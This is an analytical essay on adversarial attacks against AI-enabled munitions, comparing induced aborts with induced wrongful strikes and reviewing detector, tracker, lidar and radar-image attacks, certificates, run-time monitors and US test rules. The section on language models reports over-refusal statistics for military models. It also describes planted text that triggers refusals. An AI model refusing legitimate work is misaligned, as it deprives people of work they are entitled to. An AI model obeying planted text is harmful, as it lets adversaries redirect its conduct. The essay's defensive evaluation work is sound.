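An object detector is software that finds things in a picture and names them. *TOG* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes how detectors based on neural networks generally work. The detector proposes many rectangular boxes. For each box, it estimates the probability that there is any object inside and the probability that the object belongs to each class it has learned, such as truck or radar. Multiplying the two gives the box's score for that class. The detector then drops boxes with low scores and boxes that largely overlap a higher-scoring one, and reports the rest.

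Suppose the munition's software assigns a 97% probability that there is an object on the hill and a 96% probability that any object there is a radar. The score is 0.93 (0.97 × 0.96), just above the engagement threshold of 0.90. For a truck on the village road, the probabilities are 98% for an object and 3% for a radar, so the truck scores 0.03. An enemy who wants to save the radar must lower its score by a little over 0.03, while one who wants the munition to strike the truck must raise the truck's score by 0.87. This difference is a poor guide to the effort each attack takes, because a tiny change in a picture can change a score greatly, but it is the best intuitive reason to think that stopping the weapon is easier.

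Attackers can hide an object, make one appear, or change an object's label.

| What the attack does | What the munition does | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Hides the radar | Searches until its time runs out | Denial, by induced abort |
| Labels the radar as a truck | Leaves it alone | Denial, by induced abort (a refusal) |
| Makes a radar appear on empty ground | Dives on empty ground | Induced engagement |
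| Labels a village truck as a radar | Dives on the truck | Induced engagement and wrongful strike |
| Labels a friendly vehicle as a radar | Dives on the vehicle | Induced engagement and wrongful strike |

Hiding an object from a munition's software can also kill people. If the software aborts whenever it detects a civilian truck beside the radar, an enemy who hides the truck prevents the abort, and the strike on the radar, a valid target, kills the driver.

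### Early experiments on photographs and road signs

Chow and colleagues tried to produce all three effects in the same detectors by altering image files in ways too small for a person to see. They measured the damage as a fall in mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for how well a detector's boxes and labels match the objects in the pictures. The results for two detectors on a standard set of everyday photographs were as follows.

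| Detector | No attack | Objects hidden | False objects added | Labels changed to the runner-up | Labels changed to the least likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (larger version) | 83.4 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 4.6 | 1.7 |
| SSD512 | 79.8 | 9.9 | 8.3 | 2.2 | 0.8 |

Hiding objects was the most damaging attack on YOLOv3 and the least damaging on SSD512, so the experiment gives no general ordering of the attacks. Precision also falls whatever the type of error, which makes it a crude measure for weapons. The attack that added false objects scattered them across the image, and a munition that detected forty radars might well abort. The attackers also knew each detector's inner workings and could edit the image file, whereas an enemy on the ground normally has to change the scene in front of the camera.

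In *Seeing isn't Believing*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) tested two of the effects on real roads. Printed stickers on a stop sign hid it from a detector, and a printed poster 60 centimetres square made the detector report a stop sign where there was none. The researchers drove past each with a phone filming through the windscreen and measured the share of video frames in which the attack worked.

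| Test drive | Hiding a real sign | Making a sign appear |
|---|---|---|
| Straight road, 6 km/h | 75% | 63% |
| Crossroad, 6 km/h | 64% | 81% |
| Straight road, 30 km/h | 72% | 76% |
| Crossroad, 30 km/h | 60% | 78% |

One team put nearly equal effort into hiding a sign from one detector and making a sign appear to it, and found no evidence that hiding was easier. Making a sign appear worked better in three of the four drives, and preparing that attack took about 30 minutes of computing, compared with 35 for hiding.

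Distance mattered more. Hiding a sign worked in 89% of frames at 20 to 25 metres but only 70% at 10 to 15 metres, because a detector recognises an object better as it gets closer. Making a sign appear worked best close up, in over 98% of frames at 5 to 10 metres on a cloudy day. A diving munition keeps getting closer to its target. If the same pattern held for it, an attack that hid the radar would become less effective during the dive, while one that presented a false radar would become more effective.

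Zhao and colleagues also tested their videos on detectors that the attacks were not designed for. One of them, Mask R-CNN, missed the disguised sign in only 9% of outdoor frames but reported the false sign in 56%. The researchers suggest that its training had made it very sensitive to stop signs, so hiding one was harder than faking one. Hiding attacks designed on a different detector transferred much better, with success rates of 58% to 78% outdoors. Which type of attack is easier can therefore depend on which detector an enemy uses to design it and on how sensitive the developers have made their own.

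A poster that registers as a stop sign is more like a dummy radar than a village truck mistaken for a target. Zhao and colleagues did not try to make a real object of one kind register as another. They also tested only up to 25 metres, far less than the height from which a munition would normally search.

### Ghost cars

Self-driving cars often use lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Zhou and Park (2019) tried to make such a car detect a nonexistent obstacle. Sending false laser signals to the sensor was not enough, because the car's software did not recognize them as an object, so they had to tailor the signals to the software. A follow-up, *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020), reports an attack that made the software detect vehicles that were not there,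 with a mean success rate of about 80% against every system tested and without inside knowledge of any of them.

For lidar, researchers published a way to add an object before they published a way to delete one completely. *You Can't See Me* (2022) describes deleting real obstacles from the sensor's data and presents this as new, since earlier attacks mostly made detection worse. The order of publication is weak evidence about difficulty, because researchers choose their topics for many reasons, but it does count against any rule that hiding an object is always easier than adding one.

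The 2020 paper also contains the most encouraging result for people who want a strict standard against induced engagements. Software that checked whether a detected car blocked the laser beams behind it, as a real car does and a ghost car usually does not, cut the attack's success rate from about 80% to 5.5%. A redesigned detector cut it to about 2.3%. These figures apply only to the attacks the researchers had, and an enemy who knows about the check will try to get around it.

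### What RAND tested and what it left out

Researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, produced the best-known military study, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022). They imagined one side searching for a valuable enemy asset with aerial cameras, radar images and intercepted communications, and concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic papers imply.

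Zhang and colleagues attached printed patterns to a Jeep and drove it around a remote property while a drone filmed from as high as 400 feet. When they added the patterns to image files instead, three detectors found almost nothing. The printed patterns interfered with detection at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet, because the camera could no longer see them clearly. The researchers estimate that an enemy would need patterns at least the size of football fields to counter distant surveillance.

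A munition does come close to its target, but one diving at 50 metres a second covers the last 100 feet, about 30 metres, in 0.6 seconds. A pattern that works only at that range would probably act too late to save the radar. A small drone that approaches slowly and low would be exposed to it for longer.

The RAND study covers only hiding. The team left decoys and other false detections to future work because of time, resources and sponsor preference. The result therefore suggests that one way to stop a weapon is harder than it looks, but it does not measure how hard it is to induce an engagement, and it does not show that AI-enabled weapons resist deception in general.

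One of its calculations is relevant to the comparison. If an attack hides a vehicle in 99% of video frames, a detector running at 30 frames a second still finds it about once every 3.3 seconds, assuming that the errors are independent. Whether the weapon then strikes depends on how many frames it must detect the target in. Suppose the munition watches an object for ten seconds, or 300 frames. Suppose also that, without an attack, it would recognise the radar in every frame and never mistake the truck for a radar.

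| The munition strikes if the object scores as a radar in | Frames to spoil, to save the radar | Frames to win, to get the truck struck |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 frame | 300 | 1 |
| At least 151 frames | 150 | 151 |
| At least 240 frames | 61 | 240 |

Making the weapon strike the truck is far easier than preventing a strike on the radar under the loosest rule, and much harder under the strictest. Developers therefore partly determine which attack is easier when they write the rule, as they do when they set the engagement threshold.

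Combining sensors works the same way. Zhang and colleagues recommend it as a defence because a printed pattern that fools a camera does not fool a radar sensor. In a search for hidden objects, a detection by one sensor can be enough to alert a human analyst. But if the munition struck whenever any one sensor reported a target, an enemy could induce a strike by fooling the weakest sensor. If all its sensors had to agree, the enemy would have to fool every sensor to induce a strike but only one to prevent it.

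### Trackers and radar images since 2022

Once a detector has found a target, a tracker usually keeps the weapon pointed at it from frame to frame. *When Efficiency Becomes Fragility* (2026) describes the traditional objective of attacks on trackers as moving the tracker's box as far as possible from the real target, wherever the box ends up. If it ends up on empty ground, the result is a denial, but if it ends up on a truck, the weapon could strike the truck.

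*Banshee* (Li, Brewington and colleagues, 2026) tests the harder aim of making a drone's tracker switch from its target to another object the attacker has picked. The attack uses sound to disturb the stabilised mount that holds the drone's camera. In simulations with five trackers and the measured behaviour of two commercial mounts, the tracker switched to the wrong object in 75.0% of trials and lost its target in another 18.6%, so four in five successful attacks produced the wrong target. In bench and flight tests on a commercial drone, the overall success rate was 95.5%.

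These are the strongest recent figures against the idea that misdirecting a weapon is much harder than stopping it. Li and colleagues treat losing the target as a secondary result that often follows a failed switch to another target. Switches, which in a weapon would be induced engagements, were four times as common as losses, which would be denials.

The attack is hard to set up, though. The false target must be the same general kind of object as the real one, such as another vehicle, and within a few metres of it, with nothing else nearby. In the main version, the attacker must also have attached a device to the drone beforehand, which is much harder with a munition that soldiers guard than with a drone sent out for servicing. Li and colleagues also discuss carrying out the attack from a distance. In the radar example, a truck on the village road is a kilometre from the radar, so the enemy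 would have to wait for one to pass nearby or bring one there.

In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) attacked drones that follow a person at a set distance. A patterned umbrella made the drone's software underestimate the person's size in the picture, so the drone flew closer. In every test against a drone whose tracking model the researchers knew fully, it came near enough to be caught or to crash. The attack also worked on three commercial drones whose software they had not seen. The researchers chose to draw drones closer rather than make them lose their target because a drone that loses its target can find it again, or an operator can reselect it, whereas a captured drone is gone.

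That reason also affects the earlier argument about second chances. An attack that captures the weapon ends the sortie, but it also lets the enemy study the software and look for ways to misdirect the next weapon.

Both experiments took place at short range against civilian drones, so they do not contradict RAND's finding that printed patterns fail from high up. They do show that attacks can work outdoors on commercial products. Researchers are still studying printed patterns seen from the air, as in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026). No public study seems to have compared hiding a vehicle from an aircraft with making a harmless vehicle look like a target.

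Recent work on radar images is also mostly about evasion. Synthetic aperture radar builds a picture of the ground from radar echoes, and a metal reflector shows up as a bright spot. When Zhang and colleagues simulated reflectors on military vehicles, a detector's precision fell from 57 to 32, but retraining brought it back to 56. *SAIPAS* (2025) describes a better way of placing reflectors, which does not require knowing the radar's viewing angle. In simulation, four reflectors fooled one recognition model 69.1% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of it.

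*SRAW-Attack* (2026) notes that attacks on radar images often need more noticeable changes than attacks on photographs, which makes them harder to conceal. It also reports that some models seem robust only because they rely on the background instead of the vehicle, so tampering with the vehicle has little effect. But the same reliance could lead a munition's software to rate a truck as a likely target because it is parked where radars usually stand, and an enemy would not need to alter the truck.

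Much of the published evidence is about denial. *Object-fabrication Targeted Attack for Object Detection* (2022) found fewer studies of attacks that aim for a specific wrong result than of attacks that cause any error. This imbalance may make denial look easier than it is, because more people have tried it.

The difference in difficulty matters less to an enemy who can change the munition's software or training data, because they could plant a flaw that stops it or one that redirects it. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a report for the US Air Force, considers access through ordinary cyber weaknesses the most likely threat to AI systems. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) similarly finds that such attacks are often more practical than specially crafted inputs, provided the attacker can get in.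 The National Academies report adds that testers cannot check every possible trigger for a planted flaw.

### Refusals by language models

A weapon may also depend on a language model, for instance to turn a commander's written order into a search area or to check a planned strike against the rules of engagement. Developers train most commercial models to decline requests about violence, and often add a filter that blocks text it classifies as dangerous. An enemy who can get text to the model, for example in a message they expect to be intercepted, may be able to set off a false alarm. The resulting refusal is a denial, and if it halts an engagement, it is an induced abort.

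Some models refuse legitimate requests so often that an enemy would need little effort to make them refuse. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) tested 31 public models and three military ones on legitimate military questions developed by veterans of the US Army and special forces. The worst model refused 98.2% of the questions outright. Across the models, the rate of evasive answers ranged from 0% to 21.3%.

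*ARMOR 2025* (2026) found far fewer refusals on its own military test. The four highest refusal rates it lists are between 1.1% and 1.7%. The difference probably comes from the questions, because a request for information on weapons is more likely to trip a safety rule than a question about what the rules of engagement allow. Still, *ARMOR 2025* notes that refusals tended to cluster on high-stakes questions, such as when troops may engage.

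Wrong answers were much more common than refusals on that test. The model that refused most, Qwen 3 Next 80B, refused 1.7% of questions and had an average accuracy of 82.4%. Even if every refusal counted as an error, about nine in ten of its errors were wrong answers. Some of those answers might have indicated to a soldier that an unlawful strike was allowed.

Both studies counted refusals of ordinary questions, with no enemy involved, so they don't show whether planted text can more easily make a military model refuse a valid strike or approve a wrong one. No public test seems to have measured both. The first study recommends that closed military models never refuse. That would prevent induced refusals, but it would also remove one way such a model could stop a bad order.

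### What an enemy gains

In Increment's *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, the philosopher David Danks argues that a complex weapon will almost certainly have some way to be tricked, and that what matters is whether designers can make tricking it too hard to be worth an adversary's effort. Whether an attack is worth the effort also depends on the reward.

An attacker who stops a munition saves the radar it was aimed at and the radar's crew. If the munition has a single warhead, steering it into anything else also saves the radar, and the attacker gains whatever the wrong strike is worth. Diverting it onto a dummy adds the least, and armies have long done this with decoys and chaff. Diverting it onto a platoon from the side that launched it kills the attacker's enemies and may frighten their commander into grounding the whole fleet. One induced strike would then keep more weapons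 out of use than any jammer.

An enemy who wants to turn foreign governments against the army that launched the munition could gain even more from a strike on the village. In Latvia, a crash that injured nobody helped to bring down a government. But an enemy who arranged such a strike would be deliberately killing civilians, possibly its own, and would be blamed if exposed. Enemies will weigh that risk differently. There seems to be no public case of anyone deliberately steering an AI-enabled weapon onto civilians, so the strength of this motive is a matter of judgment.

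An enemy may prefer to induce a wrongful strike even when stopping the munition is easier. Suppose that saving the radar is worth 1 to the enemy, and that a wrongful strike is worth an extra X. Suppose also that a failed attack of either kind leaves the radar destroyed, and that both kinds require the same resources. If stopping the munition works 60% of the time, its expected value to the enemy is 0.6. If inducing a wrongful strike works a fraction q of the time, its expected value is q(1 + X).

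| Success rate of the induced strike (q) | The enemy prefers it if X is more than |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 |
| 30% | 1 |
| 5% | 11 |

If inducing a wrongful strike is nearly as easy as inducing an abort, almost any extra gain makes the strike the enemy's better choice. If the attempt succeeds only one time in twenty, the enemy must value a wrongful strike more than eleven times as much as the radar for it to be the better choice. An enemy might value it that highly as a propaganda victory in a war that depends on foreign support.

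Enemies also care about how long an attack stays usable. Zhang and colleagues point out that an army can usually retrain its software against an attack once it has found examples. They add that false detections supply those examples, while a hidden object leaves little trace. A jamming crew that wants to protect radars for months would therefore rather cause aborts that attract little notice, but an enemy who wants to film one house burning after a wrongful strike needs the attack to work only once.

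The standards of evidence for induced aborts and wrongful strikes should reflect this. A weakness that allows repeated aborts does damage in proportion to how often the enemy uses it, so its average rate matters. A weakness that allows wrongful strikes may achieve the enemy's purpose in a single use, before anyone learns of it, which is a reason to check for it before the munition enters service.

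### A fair comparison

A test in which one team tries to cause both effects on the same weapon, with equal effort, would settle the question. Testers would use the complete munition, including its detector, tracker, sensors and abort rules, with an inert warhead. Attackers would get the same knowledge, equipment and number of days to protect a radar that is a valid target as to make the munition choose a truck or a friendly vehicle. They would have to commit to one goal before each flight, so that a failed attempt to redirect the munition would not count as a success in stopping it.

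Suppose attempts to stop a weapon succeed 60% of the time and attempts to misdirect it succeed 40% of the time. By the standard formula for comparing two rates, testers would need about 95 flights for each type of attack to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If misdirecting worked only 5% of the time, about eight flights for each would be enough. Testers could simulate many of these flights if they first checked the simulation against a smaller number of real ones.

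The most useful result would show how an attack's success rate grows with the attacker's effort. If an attack works 5% of the time after a week of preparation and 50% after two months, successes would not stay rare in a long war. If the success rate of induced strikes stayed near zero even when attackers had ten times the budget, a strict standard would be realistic for that munition, and officials could reasonably focus more on induced aborts. Zhao and colleagues came closest to such a test, with a stop sign and a poster. Even for a single munition, an update to the detector or the striking rule could reverse which attack is easier.

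## Can evidence against induced wrongful strikes be made strong enough?

Developers who accept that an enemy will often make the munition abort still have to show that the enemy can't make it strike the village. Flight trials are the obvious place to start, but they can provide only limited evidence.

When the limit p is small, the opening section's formula for clean sorties comes to about 3/p, because ln(0.05) is about −3. A limit of one in 100 therefore takes about 300 sorties without a wrongful strike, and a limit of one in a million takes about three million, or 82 years for an army flying 100 trials a day. If one wrongful strike occurs during testing, claiming a rate below one in 100 takes about 475 sorties instead of 300. The count starts again whenever an update changes the software that decides what to strike.

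Three million clean sorties would still be evidence only about scenes like the ones the testers flew. The same formula also gives an enemy's odds of finding a scene that fools the software. In the earlier example, one scene in a million makes the software score a truck as a radar. An enemy with a copy of the software, perhaps from a munition that came down intact, could test three million random pictures and have a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. At 30 pictures a second, that would take about 28 hours. Staging the picture on a real road is much harder, and many of the pictures would be impossible to stage. But the enemy needs only one that can be staged, and published attacks search far more efficiently than random guessing.

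### A proof that works in one direction

A robustness certificate replaces the search with a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the software's output. Most certificates treat every kind of error alike. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that many attackers want to cause only one kind. A spammer, for example, wants junk mail to pass as ordinary mail, not the reverse. The paper's network sorts inputs into two classes and gives certificates for only one, the "sensitive" class. For the radar munition, that class would be "do not strike".

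The network turns each picture into a single number. A number above zero means "do not strike", and zero or below means "strike". The researchers build the network so that this number is a convex function of the picture, meaning its graph curves upwards like a bowl and never drops below a straight line that touches it. The line touching the graph at one picture therefore gives a minimum for the number at every other picture. Suppose a village truck gets a 6, and the line there falls by at most 0.5 for each unit by which an enemy changes the picture. The number must then stay above zero until the change reaches 12 units (6 / 0.5). This distance, the software's margin divided by its sensitivity, is the certified radius.

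Certifying a radar requires a ceiling on the output instead. If the radar's output is −3, the enemy wants to push it above zero, and a convex function can rise much faster than its tangent line. The method therefore gives a proof against induced engagements but none against induced aborts, the same asymmetry as in the uneven standard. A developer who cared more about hidden radars could flip the sign of the output during design and certify the radars. That would match the examples Pfrommer and colleagues give, such as malware and fraud, in which the attacker tries to hide something.

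They tested the method on four pairs of classes: handwritten 3s and 8s, one type of malware and other files, shirts and T-shirts, and cats and dogs. When they measured a change by summing it over all pixels, their certified radii were similar to or larger than those of every rival method. On malware files, the radii were about a hundred times larger than those of randomised smoothing, a common method that classifies many noisy copies of each input. Under two other measures of change, the radii were comparable to those of the rival methods but not the largest. Computing a certificate took two or three milliseconds, compared with two seconds to nearly two minutes for smoothing, so a munition could probably do it in flight.

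The certificate covers only small changes, though. Turning one pixel from black to white counts as a change of 1, so a radius of 12 covers an attack that completely repaints eleven pixels or alters 1,000 pixels by a hundredth each. If the truck fills 800 pixels, a painted tarpaulin over it could change the picture by up to 800. Pfrommer and colleagues warn that in malware, reordering unrelated instructions can produce a large change by this measure without changing what the program does. In a picture, moving the camera slightly can likewise alter almost every pixel.

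Developers can enlarge the radius by adding a constant to every output, but this causes more aborts. Adding 4 raises the truck's number from 6 to 10 and its radius from 12 to 20, but it also raises the radar's number from −3 to 1, so the munition no longer strikes the radar. As the constant grows, the certified radius grows without limit, and eventually the munition strikes nothing.

A certificate also requires a correct answer to begin with, so it can't help if the software already mistakes the truck for a radar. The network learned some tasks poorly. Pfrommer and colleagues showed that a network of this type could in theory sort all the cat and dog training pictures correctly, but a simple version reached only 73.4%. They list closing that gap as an open problem.

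Within those limits, the certificate fixes the weakness of the sampling calculation. Suppose testers photograph 299 trucks, chosen at random from the kind of place where the munition will fly, and the software certifies every one at a radius of 12. They can claim with 95% confidence that an enemy making changes smaller than 12 could turn fewer than one in 100 such pictures into a strike. The claim covers the worst change of that size, whether or not any tester thought of it, but it does not cover tarpaulins.

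### Aborting when a picture looks tampered with

A developer could instead let the munition abort whenever its software detects an attack. The software then wouldn't have to identify the object, but Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that this simplifies the task less than it seems to.

Tramèr's definition counts a system as robust on a picture if it classifies the untouched picture correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every version an enemy has altered by at most some size ε. Because rejecting an altered picture counts as a success, the definition fits a munition that aborts under attack. He showed how to turn such a system into a classifier that never aborts and resists changes half as large.

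The classifier first runs the system on the altered picture. If the system rejects it, the classifier searches all the pictures within ε/2 of the altered one until it finds one that the system accepts, and uses that picture's label. The search always succeeds because the original lies within ε/2 and the system accepts it. The accepted picture lies within ε of the original, so the system must have labelled it correctly.

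The search would take far too long to run in practice, but it can be used to check claims about detectors. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the results claimed for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any known one. One detector's results implied a classifier that was right on 75% of pictures, while the best real classifier managed 30% against changes of the same size. Such a detector might be an unannounced breakthrough, but Tramèr doubts it because most designers had tested only against fixed attacks, not against an enemy who adapts. Later attacks defeated many of the 14.

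Systems with mathematical certificates fit his result closely. On a standard set of small photographs, one certified classifier was provably right on 39% of pictures under any change of up to 4 out of 255 brightness levels per pixel. A certified system that could also reject pictures reached 37% for changes of up to 8 levels.

Tramèr's proof requires correct answers for every class, but a similar construction works for a munition that only has to avoid false strikes. Suppose the munition strikes every undisturbed radar and never strikes a truck whose picture an enemy has changed by up to ε. Anyone could then build a slow classifier that resists changes of up to ε/2 in both directions, by calling a picture a radar if the munition would strike any picture within ε/2 of it. The classifier recognises a radar altered by up to ε/2 because the original picture, which the munition would strike, is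 within that distance. It never mistakes a truck altered by the same amount for a radar, because every picture within ε/2 of the altered one is within ε of the original truck, and the munition strikes none of those.

If nobody can build software that resists both induced aborts and induced wrongful strikes when the attacker's changes are of a given size, then nobody can build software that avoids wrongful strikes at twice that size, however many aborts the army accepts. This ignores the computing time that the slow classifier would need. Tolerating aborts therefore at most doubles the size of change the software can withstand without a wrongful strike, which helps against faint changes but is far too little against a tarpaulin.

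The proof does not extend to printed patches, because patches are usually measured by how many neighbouring pixels they cover, and that measure lacks a mathematical property the proof requires. An abort rule may therefore help more against a sticker on a truck than against faint changes across the whole picture. The rule would also give the enemy an easy way to stop the munition.

### Barriers that can only stop a strike

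Tolerating aborts is more useful when developers add simple devices that can forbid a strike but never start one. If such a device wrongly forbids a strike, the munition aborts, and if it fails to forbid one, the munition is no worse than it was without the device. Testers can then assume the worst, that the enemy completely controls the recognition software, and check whether anything else keeps the munition out of a village.

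A run-time monitor is a small program that checks the main software's actions and blocks any that break a fixed rule. Its designers keep it simple enough to examine line by line, which nobody can do with a neural network. The munition could carry several such monitors.

| Barrier | Wrongful strike it stops | Way past it | Fault it could share with another part |
|---|---|---|---|
| The warhead arms only inside the commander's box | A dive on the village | A truck drives into the box | The clock, if the munition works out its position from its own movements |
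| A receiver must pick up the radar's transmissions | A dive on a silent truck disguised as a radar | The enemy puts a transmitter beside the truck | A program that merges the receiver's signal with the camera's and lets a high camera score outweigh it |
| A monitor vetoes sudden jumps of the aim point | A switch from the radar to a distant truck during the dive | The truck stands a few metres from the radar | The camera, if the monitor relies on the same pictures |
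| A time limit ends the search | A strike long after the commander last checked the area | The truck arrives within the time limit | The clock |

Two of these barriers, the box and the time limit, depend on the clock. The Patriot battery at Dhahran failed because its clock ran slow. A munition that measures its own acceleration multiplies it by time to get speed, and by time again to get distance, so a faulty clock would move the edge of the box and lengthen the time limit at the same time. Both barriers might still pass every test that checks them separately. A wrong map would also defeat the box, because the device would work as designed but let the warhead arm over the wrong ground.

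Two barriers protect much less well if even a small share of their failures have a common cause. If each barrier fails to stop one forbidden strike in 100 and their failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000. If one in ten of each barrier's failures comes from a cause that defeats both, they fail together about once in 925, which is nearly eleven times as often. Testers can look for common causes by deliberately slowing the clock, corrupting the map, blinding the camera and cutting the power to each part in turn, and recording which barriers fail together. An enemy who has captured a munition can run the same tests.

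Supporters of tolerance would have to accept that, with the radio receiver, an enemy crew would make the munition abort by switching off its own radar, without a disguise or jammer. In 1999, a radar shutdown was enough to send a missile astray into Bulgaria, so a commander who wants this barrier needs to know what the munition does after it aborts.

No barrier in the table protects a villager who drives a truck through the box past a working radar. The receiver picks up real transmissions, the position is right and the time limit hasn't expired, so only the recognition software can tell the truck from the radar.

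### What US testers must check

*DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on 9 December 2024, governs operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Live-fire testing must include attempts to deceive the system and to poison its data. Testers must also withhold some test data from the developers, evaluate the consequences of errors, and support the monitoring of fielded systems, including automatic means of disengaging them.

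The manual doesn't apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward, until test methods for them mature. It would cover a recogniser trained on labelled pictures of radars and trucks, but not a language model that checks a planned strike against the rules of engagement.

The manual sets no separate standards for wrongful strikes and failures to strike. The closest it comes is requiring three measures of a model's performance. Accuracy is the share of all classifications that are correct. Precision is the share of objects classified as targets that really are targets, and recall is the share of real targets that the model finds.

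| | Radars struck | Trucks struck | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious munition | 48 | 0 | 97.8% | 100% | 68.6% |
| Eager munition | 70 | 22 | 97.8% | 76.1% | 100% |

Accuracy is the same for both, although one misses 22 radars and the other hits 22 trucks. Precision and recall differ between them, but precision counts a strike on a dummy radar in an empty field the same as a strike on a village truck, and it changes with the number of trucks in the sample. An officer comparing wrongful strikes with aborts needs the counts, broken down by type of object and type of attack.

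The manual's examples of safety concerns are accidents, mistakes and misuse that could harm "users, equipment, or other systems", with no mention of civilians. But it also requires test plans to satisfy Directive 3000.09 where it applies, and that directive addresses unintended engagements.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) covers the earlier tests that guide a system's design. It recommends practices including assurance cases, adversarial testing and runtime assurance, which means checking a system while it operates. According to its summary, taking people out of continuous control moves responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester, and opaque AI components lead to unknown performance in untested situations. Neither the summary nor the section headings distinguish wrongful strikes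 from failures to strike.

Rules also need people to carry them out. The Government Accountability Office reported on the Pentagon's responsible-AI work on 14 October 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's plan were still incomplete in April. In February, only three of ten posts in the division responsible for the work were filled. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

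The auditors also surveyed officials about ten AI projects, some of which identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* reports that six of the ten officials had identified risks in using their project in operations, four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's responsible-AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their project after deployment. Most had taken at least initial steps to apply the principles, and some projects were at an early stage. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, so it can't show how common these gaps are, and it did not test whether anyone could deceive the weapons.

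The most important finding is that the three officials did not know about monitoring. Evidence about an enemy goes out of date, as the Excalibur shell's record in Ukraine suggests, and an army that stops monitoring a weapon after fielding it will not notice when this happens. The Pentagon agreed with the auditors' recommendations on staffing and on a charter for the council, but had not carried them out by 22 October.

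### An assurance argument for the radar munition

Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, propose a way to collect such evidence in one place. They work for the Pentagon's AI office, the research organisation MITRE and the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University. Their framework starts from the top-level claim that, within its defined scope, the system will "achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks", but leaves the organisations involved to decide which risks are acceptable.

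Two of their definitions affect the comparison between aborts and wrongful strikes. They count damage to "mission outcomes" as a harm, and they call any event that leads to a harm a mishap. An abort that leaves a radar able to guide missiles would therefore be a mishap, although the military safety standard that they adapt would mostly leave it out. The top claim holds only within a defined scope, which has to include enemy attacks. Otherwise, a developer could answer almost any attack by saying that it took the munition outside that scope.

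The top claim that the opening section suggests for the radar munition does this, because it specifies a jamming strength. It would also need a limit on flight time, perhaps 40 minutes, and an expiry date, perhaps 90 days after testing. It would rest on three narrower claims.

1. A test team with a copy of the software and sixty days to prepare can make the munition strike a civilian, a protected object or a friendly unit in fewer than one attempt in 100.
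2. Under the jamming that the enemy is known to have, the munition hits a valid radar in about six sorties in ten, and every commander who may launch it has that figure, its date and its margin of error.
3. For every way in which an enemy can stop the munition, and at every stage of its flight, somebody has established what happens next and who could be hurt.

The claim about wrongful strikes would need evidence from several sources. Certificates on 299 randomly chosen trucks would cover small changes to the picture. Attacks staged by a test team with inert warheads would cover larger changes, such as disguises, false signals and decoys. If 299 of these attacks all failed, that would support the limit of one in 100 for those kinds of attack by that team. The tests that break one part at a time would show whether the barriers fail independently.

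One induced strike on a truck in the first few dozen attempts would defeat the claim, as would a shared fault that disables both the box and the time limit. The record of 299 failed attempts, though accurate, would be useless against an attack the team had not considered. An enemy with a year and several captured munitions might also succeed where a team with sixty days could not. The friendly platoon's movement is a separate weakness. Soldiers advancing at three kilometres an hour cover two kilometres during a forty-minute flight, so they could be outside the box at launch and inside it when the munition dives.

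The evidence on denial is easier to collect. If testers fly 100 sorties against the expected jamming and 60 hit, the 95% confidence interval for the hit rate is about 50% to 70%. They should fly some of the munitions together, because a commander who launches five needs to know whether one jammer stops all five. A new enemy jammer would invalidate this claim within weeks, and the claim would also fail if the army kept the figure in a classified annex that the platoon's commander never saw. If the hit rate turned out to be 40%, the claim would still serve its purpose, which is disclosure, as long as the developers updated the number. The commander and the officials who approve the weapon should decide whether 40% is good enough.

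To support the claim about what follows an abort, developers could draw a twelve-box grid that pairs each stage of the munition's flight (flying out, searching, diving and coming down) with each failure an enemy might cause (losing its position, losing its target or refusing to strike). For a munition that loses its target during the dive, for example, they would record how far it flies on, whether the warhead is still live, and what lies below. For one that refuses to strike while searching, they would record who warns the helicopter crews that the radar has survived. Two methods listed in the Pentagon's guidebook would help: failure path testing and system-theoretic process analysis, which looks for ways a system's controls can lead to harm.

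This claim fails if an incident fits none of the twelve boxes or if any box contains an assumption. "It will probably land in a field" is an assumption until someone has mapped where jammed munitions fall. Filling in the grid doesn't prove that it covers every incident, but a reviewer can challenge it box by box, which is much easier than challenging a general assurance that aborts are safe. The reviewer should also look for ways an enemy could exploit the abort rule.

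### What would settle the question

The evidence against an induced strike on the village itself could probably be made strong enough. A mechanism that uses no camera input would have to prevent the munition from arming outside a box whose edge lies well short of the houses. Engineers know how to test such a mechanism and can limit the damage from a stray munition by disarming it, but someone would still have to check the map and the clock.

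The evidence isn't strong enough now to rule out an induced strike on a civilian truck inside the box. Barriers don't protect a truck there, published certificates cover changes far smaller than a coat of paint, and a failed attack is weak evidence that a better attacker would fail. An army can avoid relying on this evidence only by using the munition where it has good reason to expect no civilian trucks, or by having a person check for them.

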